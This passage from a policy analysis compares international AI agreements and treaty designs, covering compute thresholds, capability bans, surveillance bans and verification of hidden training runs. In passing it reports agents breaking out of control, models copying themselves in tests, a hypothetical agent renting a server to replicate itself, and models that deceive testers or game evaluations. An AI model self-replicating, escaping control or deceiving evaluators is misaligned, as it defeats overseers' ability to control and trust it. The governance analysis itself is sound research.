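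The one sentence that touches on rights requires that AI "be developed and used in line with international law". International law includes human rights treaties, but the sentence only refers each government to the duties it already has, and those duties differ. Eighteen of the 20 countries at the launch are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not, so they could endorse the sentence without taking on the covenant's duties.

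There is little reason for a page about frontier models to cover housing offices or police cameras, and leaving out rights does not imply hostility to them. Still, the leaders included one concern besides safety, which was to avoid "widening the gap between countries" in access to the benefits of AI. They could have added a short clause on rights as well.

In March 2026 The Elders, a group of retired statesmen and UN officials that Nelson Mandela founded, published a declaration that covers both kinds of danger. It warns of possibly catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and then of mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of civil liberties. Unlike serving leaders, the retired presidents in the group have no intelligence services to protect from limits on surveillance.

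Some campaigners thought the leaders' requests too weak. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the week's calls but asked every country for immediate measures. He wanted countries to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. None of these demands is a rights-based use ban, so even a much tougher Call might not have combined the two kinds of prohibition.

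### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks after the Call, nine governments and nine companies signed the declaration that the Élysée calls the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and Chinese developers are not on the list.

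The signatories promise an evaluation framework that would focus on loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model they control, even during training or internal use.

The wording on incidents is softer. The signatories "recognize the value" of aligning their reporting arrangements and sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

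The break-out by OpenAI's agents in July would plainly count as an AI control incident under the declaration. If a police force found that its face recognition system had led officers to arrest dozens of innocent people, it would be hard to call that a cyber incident or a loss of control. A lawyer might argue that the arrests were early signals of "serious harm", which the declaration also mentions, but the signatories were evidently thinking of something else.

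The protection for whistleblowers has a similar limit. Governments promise secure and confidential channels for people who raise concerns about "systemic risks" on reasonable grounds, without fear of retaliation, but the declaration doesn't define the term. An engineer at OpenAI who feared a model was deceiving its testers would probably qualify, while a clerk who thought a benefits office was scoring claimants unlawfully would be much less sure of protection.

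The declaration also recognises a need for legal frameworks that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Such frameworks could help victims of a catastrophe, but people who suffer individual rights violations would need other laws.

### Which states have signed what

Sources differ on how many countries are behind the Call. The official announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. This matches the published list, which includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. Aguirre's institute reported 22 countries, apparently by counting signatures. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day after the launch, which suggests that one more had joined. The Call remains open to further leaders, so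 the figures below cover only the launch.

The second table compares the supporters of the two texts with those of the Council of Europe's convention.

| Link to the convention | Call for Control (20 countries at launch) | Paris Declaration (9 governments) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed it in their own name | Canada, Iceland, Moldova, Norway | Canada, Japan, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Covered only through the EU | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | Finland, France, Netherlands |
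| Neither | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Sierra Leone |

Five countries appear in both columns, so the two texts have 24 supporters between them. Fifteen of the 24 have signed the convention or come under it through the EU. But of the 20 states that have signed the convention in their own name, 14 appear in neither column, including Switzerland, Ukraine, Israel and the United States.

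Seven of the nine countries in the bottom row have not had a chance to sign the convention, because they cannot join until it is in force. Their missing signatures therefore do not show that they want safe frontier models but no rights treaty. The other two could have signed, Türkiye as a Council of Europe member and Australia as a participant in the talks. All nine did adopt UNESCO's Recommendation, which includes a sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance.

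The signatures also don't show whether some governments signed the Call because it left rights out, since nobody offered them a version with a clause on surveillance. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on civil liberties, has for years rated Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates "not free". Such a clause might have put these governments off, or they might have signed anyway, as they adopted UNESCO's sentence, because neither text binds them.

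A signature on a non-binding text can't show what a state would ratify either. A prime minister can endorse aims without asking parliament or funding inspectors, and a successor can ignore them. A missing signature is also hard to interpret. The United Kingdom had not signed the Call when it launched, but according to Stanciuc, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. In November, the UK signed the Paris Declaration.

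### The United States and China

The two countries that MIRI's draft needs as founders are missing from both texts. On 22 September, the day after the Call was launched, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He objected to international control whatever its subject, so his objection counts against a separate multilateral treaty on frontier AI as much as against a combined one.

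American companies have taken a different position from their government. Aguirre's institute reports that, the day after Trump spoke, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. All three companies later signed the Paris Declaration, which the US government did not sign. But a company can drop such a promise whenever it wants, and it can't make its state join a treaty or force competitors to follow the same rules.

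Counting signatures to the Council of Europe's AI convention can overstate its current support. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Two years later, the United States is still listed as a signatory, under a president who rejects international governance of AI altogether.

China's absence is harder to interpret. It has not endorsed the Call or the Paris Declaration, but in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, so it doesn't object to international AI institutions in principle. It may not want to sign a text that others wrote, or may object to outside evaluation of its models. A dispute about rights is an unlikely explanation, because nothing in the Call would have obliged China to change how it monitors its own population.

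There is some evidence that the United States and China would accept a narrow agreement before a broad one. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a July commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks while they disagree about nearly everything else. The narrow American-Chinese deal on AI incidents is consistent with this. If so, the two countries share an interest in catastrophic-risk prohibitions but not in use bans, which favours keeping the two separate, at least at first. But the commentary appeared before Trump's speech, and the incidents deal commits each country to much less than MIRI's draft would. Under that draft, Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs inside American data centres, and American inspectors would do the same in China.

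## Defining what is banned: by use, by capability or by computing power

Before American and Chinese inspectors could approve or refuse a training run, their governments would have to agree on exactly what was banned. Drafters can define a ban by the purpose of a use, its effect on people, what a system can do, or an input that inspectors can measure, usually the amount of computation used in training. The table applies two of these, purpose and capability, to a ban on mass surveillance and a ban on self-replicating AI.

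| | By use | By capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | No party shall use AI, or let others use it, to identify people in public places on a large scale without suspecting them individually. | No party shall permit an AI system that can identify people from images of public places. |
| Self-replicating AI | No party shall use an AI system, or let others use it, for the purpose of making it copy itself. | No party shall permit an AI system that can copy itself to other computers without human approval. |

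Surveillance is easier to define by use and self-replication by capability, which is awkward for anyone who wants one definition for a combined treaty.

### Proving a purpose or an effect

Enforcing the use-based ban on surveillance requires proving why an agency ran the software. Contracts, search logs, internal orders and staff testimony can show this. The ban clearly applies if a police force matches every face at a railway station against a national identity register. Unfortunately, it also applies to a rescue service that identifies thousands of flood survivors from photographs to reunite families. It does not cover a city that installs cameras to manage traffic and keeps the footage, until an official searches that footage for faces.

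A use-based ban on self-replication requires proof that somebody wanted the system to copy itself, but a system can dangerously copy itself without anyone wanting it to. For example, a company might instruct an AI agent to keep a website running whatever happens. When its server is about to close, the agent rents another one and starts a copy of itself there. Nobody has broken the ban, because nobody asked for a copy. Yet the ban would prohibit a safety researcher from ordering a model to copy itself inside a sealed test network to find out whether it can.

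An effect-based definition avoids questions about motive by forbidding AI that causes a stated harm. For surveillance, the harm might be that people become too afraid to attend lawful protests. Investigators would have to prove both that people stayed away and that AI was the reason. The rule could wrongly ban a harmless camera scheme if a false rumour about it scared people away. It would also miss a well-hidden programme, because people would not know about the cameras and so would not be deterred.

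Proof of a catastrophic effect comes too late to prevent it, so drafters have to write rules about the risk instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian law of this kind, which requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The size of the harm is clear, but deciding what "could plausibly contribute" to it requires a forecast. That may be tolerable in a duty to assess risks, but a ban with the same wording could cover any model that is good at chemistry. A developer who sincerely thought a self-replicating system was harmless would also see no reason to stop.

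### What a system can do

A face-matching model turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A phone can store its owner's list and unlock when the face in front of the camera closely matches it. A surveillance network compares every passer-by with a register of millions of people in the same way. The model can be identical in both cases and would get the same score in a laboratory test. The capability-based ban in the table would therefore outlaw the software behind phone unlocking and passport gates, yet governments could still track people by their phone signals.

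Drafters could assess the whole installation rather than the model, by counting the cameras that feed it and the faces in its register. This would distinguish a phone from a city-wide network, but not a border agency that checks travellers against a large passport register from one that uses the same equipment to follow them home. The treaty would still need a rule about purpose to distinguish between those agencies.

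*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a duty on developers to build systems that refuse to conduct surveillance. This could work for a general assistant, because the user has to put the request into words. A face-matching model receives two pictures and returns a number, so there is no stated request for it to refuse.

An advantage of banning self-replication by capability is that nobody needs to prove intent. Testers can put a system in a sealed network, give it ordinary tools and see whether it produces a working copy of itself. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that, when instructed to copy themselves, a model from Meta succeeded in half of the trials and one from Alibaba in nine out of ten.

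But the wording in the table is too broad. Copying a model mostly means moving a large file and starting a program, and an agent that can do this with permission can also do it without. Read literally, the ban would cover any competent software agent that can reach its own files. It would also miss a system that could not copy itself when tested but can once a user adds a missing tool. A better draft would ban operating a system that has both the skill to copy itself and access to its own files, so a developer could comply by blocking that access.

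### How far testers can measure capabilities

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West. A meeting in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its first red line rules out AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The others concern AI systems that seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive their designers and regulators about any of this. All the red lines concern what a system does or can do, whatever the user's purpose, and none is a rights-based use ban.

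Copying is the easiest of these to test because it consists of identifiable actions. Power-seeking is much harder to test. The post on the OECD's site gives two unclear cases, a persuasive answer and an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task. It tentatively suggests defining power-seeking as actions that leave the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. That definition would be testable, but it might also cover installing a software update.

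The weapons line forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design such weapons, so testers need a baseline for comparison. They can give one group of volunteers an AI system and another group none, and measure the difference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers choose inconsistent baselines. Jackson and colleagues expect AI to become so embedded in ordinary work that records of what people achieve without it will be hard to find. They also note that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the forbidden amount of help, has no numerical threshold.

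For cyberattacks, testers can build a simulated network and let the system attack it. This is more realistic than exam questions, but the "serious financial losses" mentioned in the IDAIS line depend on how well the real target defends itself. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that a capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. For example, the same model poses different risks to a bank with good security and a hospital with poor security.

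Deception may matter most, because a system that can mislead its testers could appear to comply with every other ban. The 22 experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried about models that recognise when they are being tested, and about developers or models gaming the results.

The self-improvement part of the copying line is also hard to measure, even with unusual access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A treaty inspector would need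 to see such evidence and would still have to interpret it.

Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. To rule out a capability, testers need a task hard enough for failure to be reassuring, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that such tasks are becoming scarce. This is a serious problem for a ban that allows only systems without the forbidden capability. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would make developers demonstrate that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines. The post on the OECD's site supports that burden of proof but concedes that developers of today's language models probably can't meet it, so the rule, taken literally, would stop most frontier releases. Some people in AI safety would welcome that, but few governments have shown any sign of accepting it.

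Existing thresholds also differ from one another. OpenAI's safety framework describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That damage figure is at least a hundred times the Californian one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls OpenAI's description vague because it attaches no probabilities to specific risks, and gives OpenAI zero for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. The Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, refers to capability thresholds but defines none. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (September 2026) objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on AI that improves itself, and asks governments for a common threshold that outsiders could verify.

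Capability lines still have some use. Testers can already catch a model that copies itself in a sealed network, and a treaty could start from a positive result like that. But testers can't yet certify that a model is safely below a line.

### Counting the computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes limiting training by the resulting system's capabilities as the preferable approach. It uses computation instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained.

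A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

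A model with 100 billion parameters (N = 10¹¹) and 10 trillion training tokens (D = 10¹³) requires C = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A treaty limit of 10²⁵ would allow this run, but a limit of 10²⁴ would forbid it. Actual thresholds differ by at least this factor of ten. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ and that a former American order required reports at 10²⁶. MIRI's draft requires approval for runs above 10²² and bans those above 10²⁴.

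Inspectors can check such a figure from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. According to the MIRI draft, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, the example run would take 16 chips twelve years, or 16,000 chips four to five days.

Even a count of operations needs careful drafting. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations with the smaller number and 6 × 10²⁵ with the larger one. If a treaty set a limit of 10²⁵ without defining N, its parties could argue about whether that training run was legal.

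A compute threshold covers huge but harmless models, such as those that forecast the weather, and misses small models trained on dangerous biological data. It doesn't help against surveillance, because training a face-matching model takes far less computation than any of these limits. A new limit also comes too late for models that already exist. The MIRI drafters counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025, many of them free to download, so their draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of old models.

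### Why the number goes stale

Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match the example model with a ninth of the computation, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the limit of 10²⁴. The treaty would then allow a level of ability that it used to forbid, even though its text had not changed.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures such improvements by their "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 on a test means that the improved model does as well as an unimproved one with five times the training computation. With that gain, a model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just within the limit, would match one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on that test, though the gain may not carry over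 to other tasks.

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, this training probably adds more capability per operation than the earlier stage does. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning as training. It does not count computation that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a developer could still get better answers from a legal model by letting it work on each problem for longer.

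An alternative is to measure what the first stage of training achieved rather than what went into it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word in text it hasn't seen. A lower perplexity means a better model. Unlike a compute limit, perplexity would reflect better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than raw compute for this reason.

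Anthropic's chief science officer replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He accepts that the measure is an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning. His most telling example, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity than its o3 model but scores only 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that a developer could very easily make its figure look worse without weakening the model. That would probably matter in a treaty between rivals, though it may not matter much among companies that want to cooperate.

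Any numerical threshold will become outdated, so a treaty needs a way to change it without a new round of ratification. Treaties usually let a technical body set the number or put it in an annex that is easier to amend. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could let a stricter limit expire. Drafters could reverse this default with a limit that falls every year unless the parties agree to keep it. Inaction would then no longer weaken the treaty, though governments might dislike ratifying a rule that tightens automatically.

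Bans on uses go out of date more slowly. A ban on identifying people in public places without grounds for suspicion would mean much the same even if face matching became ten times cheaper.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 addresses a similar problem, because many chemicals that can kill people also have peaceful uses. Under its *general purpose criterion*, toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

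The convention backs this rule with three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. The strictest schedule contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. The lists guide inspection and do not define the weapon. Chlorine is on none of them, because water companies and factories need so much of it. It still counted as a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns, as international investigators concluded they had.

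The parties can update the schedules, but not quickly. They added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020. If the computation needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, it would have fallen to about a twelfth of its original level in that time. However, the delay did not make Novichok legal, because the rule about purpose already covered chemists working on a new poison.

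This design suits surveillance well. A treaty could permit face matching for unlocking devices and checking passports, as long as the number of cameras and the size of the face register fitted those purposes. A phone maker that stored one face on each phone would comply, but a city that kept a register of every resident's face would not, even if it claimed to be managing traffic. Inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the city intended.

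A rule based on purpose, like the one for chemicals, suits self-replicating AI badly. Sarin stays in its container unless somebody releases it, so it makes sense to ask what its owner intends. But a developer with entirely peaceful aims can still build a superintelligence or a system that copies itself out of control, and nearly every AI company could claim good intentions as a defence. For such systems, the treaty would instead have to rely on a list of forbidden capabilities and compute thresholds that applies whatever the developer intended.

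### One article on definitions or two

The case for one article is that people worry about both kinds of danger together and want terms to be used consistently. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) reports that participants in one discussion raised loss of control, biological and nuclear threats, and human rights and justice as areas for red lines. But these subject areas do not define what would be banned, and the participants did not reach full consensus on specific red lines.

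Even the term "artificial intelligence" is hard to define. MIRI worries that the definition in its draft is too broad, and wants to refine it to exclude "obviously-safe" systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. That makes sense for a treaty against superintelligence, but a ban on mass surveillance has to cover image recognition, and a ban on social scoring may have to cover software hardly more advanced than a spreadsheet. A definition narrow enough for the catastrophic-risk prohibitions would exempt much of what human rights advocates want to forbid, while a broad one could apply rules meant for a few companies to every office that owns a computer.

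The two parts also need different rules about intent. A use ban has to consider purpose, because otherwise it would outlaw phones and other ordinary devices that can be put to a banned use. A catastrophic-risk prohibition has to apply regardless of purpose, since an exception for good intentions would excuse the people most likely to cause a disaster.

Each part of a combined treaty needs its own definition of what it forbids, while a short common article could define neutral terms such as "developer" and "jurisdiction". A single treaty can contain both definitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a rule about purpose with lists of substances, and the EU's AI Act has both a list of banned practices and a compute threshold. Drafters would need to specify that complying with one part doesn't excuse breaching the other. Otherwise, a government that used a frontier model to analyse footage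 from its cameras might argue that the surveillance was legal because the model had passed its safety tests.

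## How a breach would be detected

A secret training run leaves traces in chip sales, electricity use and network traffic, while a secret surveillance programme leaves them in contracts, search logs and the memories of the people who run it. A treaty that bans both therefore needs two largely separate ways of gathering evidence.

### Finding the chips

Suppose a state secretly trains a model on 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% utilisation, meaning that they average 40% of their top speed. Together they perform

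16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

and reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. They pass 10²⁴, the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in under two days. Inspectors who visited once a month could miss the whole run.

Most of the warning therefore comes before training starts, while the state is buying chips and putting up buildings. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take 12 months. A state that misuses a data centre it already has gives no such warning.

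Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, MIRI's draft first requires each party to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The register must give the location, type and number of chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Each party must update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors have watched them being destroyed.

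Inspectors can compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. This should work well for new chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. It works less well for chips already in circulation. The MIRI drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the cluster in the example would need at most a sixth of them.

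Larger sites are also easier to find. The drafters think that states could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 16,000 of them need about 11 megawatts before cooling. That much power use is suspicious in an office block but not in a steelworks, so the drafters would send inspectors into aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them to data centres.

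If a party suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours of approval. Each party can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But approval requires consensus on the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. To detect a breach by one of these two states, the most important in the treaty, the draft therefore relies on other governments' spies and satellites, and on the suspicion that blocking an inspection would cause.

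The procedure is also slow. A state accused of a breach has five days to explain itself, and in that time the cluster in the example would perform nearly three times the permitted number of operations.

### Checking what the chips do

The operator of a declared data centre may say that its chips are only running finished models for customers (*inference*) while secretly using some of the chips to train a new model.

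*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six mostly independent ways to detect a breach: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It rates the methods that rely on people as the closest to ready. It will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

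Power readings show why. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply ought to limit how much work the chips can do. However, the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the operator declares C operations, each of which could honestly cost anything from r_low to r_high, while a hidden operation costs r_hidden. Ignoring cooling and other overheads, the operator can hide up to

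H = C × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

operations by running the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the saved energy on something else. If a declared operation costs between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy and a hidden one costs 0.5, an operator who declares 100 operations can hide 40.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. Under the paper's tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work to measure its true energy use, the upper limit on hidden work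 fell to 5.9%.

Even 5.9% is a lot in a large data centre. If the same figure applied to the 16,000 chips above, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. This is an upper bound, but inspectors still could not rely on power readings alone.

A more detailed signal gives better results, at least on a small scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a small model. A detector that had learned only these permitted patterns caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

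The operator can corrupt the recordings, though. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, and its behaviour on permitted work did not reveal the failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and then test the detector with training they knew about. An alarm also proves only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector reacted almost continuously to ordinary non-AI computing, so a person would have to investigate each alarm to decide whether it was a breach.

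Inspectors can get more direct evidence by rerunning part of the declared work, as Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but they need a trustworthy record of the original work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. The design is still schematic and does not address undeclared chips.

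Companies could also keep the records themselves. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company log the type of every job it runs, such as research or serving customers, and the chip-hours the job uses. They think companies could cheat the basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but that extra audits could limit the error to about 6%.

Chips that count their own operations in a way the owner can't falsify are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. H100s already contain counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and owners can access them through firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years for enough of them to come into use.

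| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and sales records | Who owns chips | Usable now, but misses smuggled chips |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Usable now, weak for small sites |
| Physical inspection | Whether a site contains chips | Usable now if the state admits inspectors |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and training runs | Usable now, reliability unknown |
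| Power and current sensors | Whether work fits the declaration | Laboratory tests |
| Traffic recording and reruns | What declared chips computed | Research and early designs |
| Secure counters inside chips | Total operations | Years from wide use |

If a treaty were signed next year, its parties could probably detect a large new data centre. Rivals could not yet have strong assurance about what happens inside each other's data centres unless they accepted inspectors on site all the time or switched the chips off. MIRI's draft provides for both.

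### How surveillance comes to light

Suppose instead that a treaty bans the mass identification of people in public, and a police force starts doing it anyway. The earliest trace is usually a purchase, because the force needs cameras, software and a contractor. Public bodies often have to advertise large contracts, so journalists and campaigners can read the notices. In countries with freedom of information laws, they can also request the contract. An intelligence agency with a secret budget leaves much less for them to find.

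Later evidence comes from people. Someone who suspects that software is the reason the police keep stopping them may complain to a regulator or go to court. An auditor with legal powers can read the search logs, and an employee can leak them.

A court can sometimes rule against a system without seeing its software. In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI combined government data to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. Campaigners sued in March 2018. The state never disclosed the risk model, but in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, partly because nobody could check how the system worked.

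The police data platform in Xinjiang is the best-documented case of large-scale state surveillance of this kind. From August 2016, the region's police advertised contracts for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch used such notices and interviews to describe the system publicly in February 2018. It also obtained a copy of the app that officers used, and security engineers reverse-engineered it to see what information it collected and which behaviour it treated as suspicious. Human Rights Watch published those findings in May 2019. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents, including a police bulletin reporting that the platform had flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The UN human rights office published its own assessment in August 2022, six years after the first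 notices.

Detection was quicker in Canada, though the police there also began with a denial. In October 2019 the national police force, the RCMP, started using Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of pictures collected from the internet. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. The RCMP told the country's privacy commissioner that it did not use Clearview, and admitted using it only in late February, after somebody had stolen the company's client list. The commissioner, who could demand records, concluded in June 2021 that the RCMP had broken privacy law. The RCMP could not properly account for most of its searches.

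An official finding came 20 months after first use, in a democracy with a free press and an independent regulator. Such delays would ruin a prohibition on training dangerous models. They do less damage to a use ban, because a surveillance programme usually continues for years and a late order to stop it still helps people. Both cases were detected, though, and nobody knows how many other programmes have stayed secret.

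The Xinjiang evidence also relied on people outside the government's control. China could have rejected a regulator's questions, and Chinese courts were unlikely to order disclosure. A treaty that left detection to national institutions would be least effective in countries like China, where it is most needed.

### Why counting chips does not reveal purpose

Imagine that a city's cameras record 10 million faces a day, and that police match each one against a register of 10 million people. Turning a picture into a list of numbers might take 2 × 10¹⁰ operations. Comparing that list with the whole register takes about another 10¹⁰, if each comparison needs 500 multiplications and 500 additions. The daily total is

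10⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations.

One of the chips in the earlier example, at 40% utilisation, finishes this in 12.5 minutes. Finding the faces in the video takes more computation, but chips inside the cameras can do that. The whole programme could run on far fewer than the 16 chips at which MIRI's draft requires registration.

Inspectors would not learn much more about how a model is used if the cluster were larger. The same model, on the same chips, can summarise medical notes for a hospital or informants' reports for a secret police force. A register shows where the chips are, and a current sensor shows roughly what kind of computation they perform, but neither shows whose data is being processed or what an official will do with the answer. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes a related difficulty in arms control, where almost all technology has both civilian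 and military uses and states want to restrict the military uses without losing the civilian ones.

Rerunning a job is the exception, because inspectors may see its inputs. In a face-matching job, those inputs include the faces of the people the ban is meant to protect.

### Transparency against security

States can refuse inspection even when they have nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model of two rivals, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. Inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also reveal weaknesses that the watching state could exploit.

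Let τ be the probability that inspectors detect cheating. The watching state needs τ to be at least τ_min, which is higher when cheating would bring a large advantage quickly. The inspected state will accept no more than τ_max, because beyond that point inspections would reveal so much that its rival would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections requires

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max.

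The rivals disagree about monitoring when inspections could also expose secrets unrelated to cheating. If inspections revealed only cheating, the rivals could always find an acceptable level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

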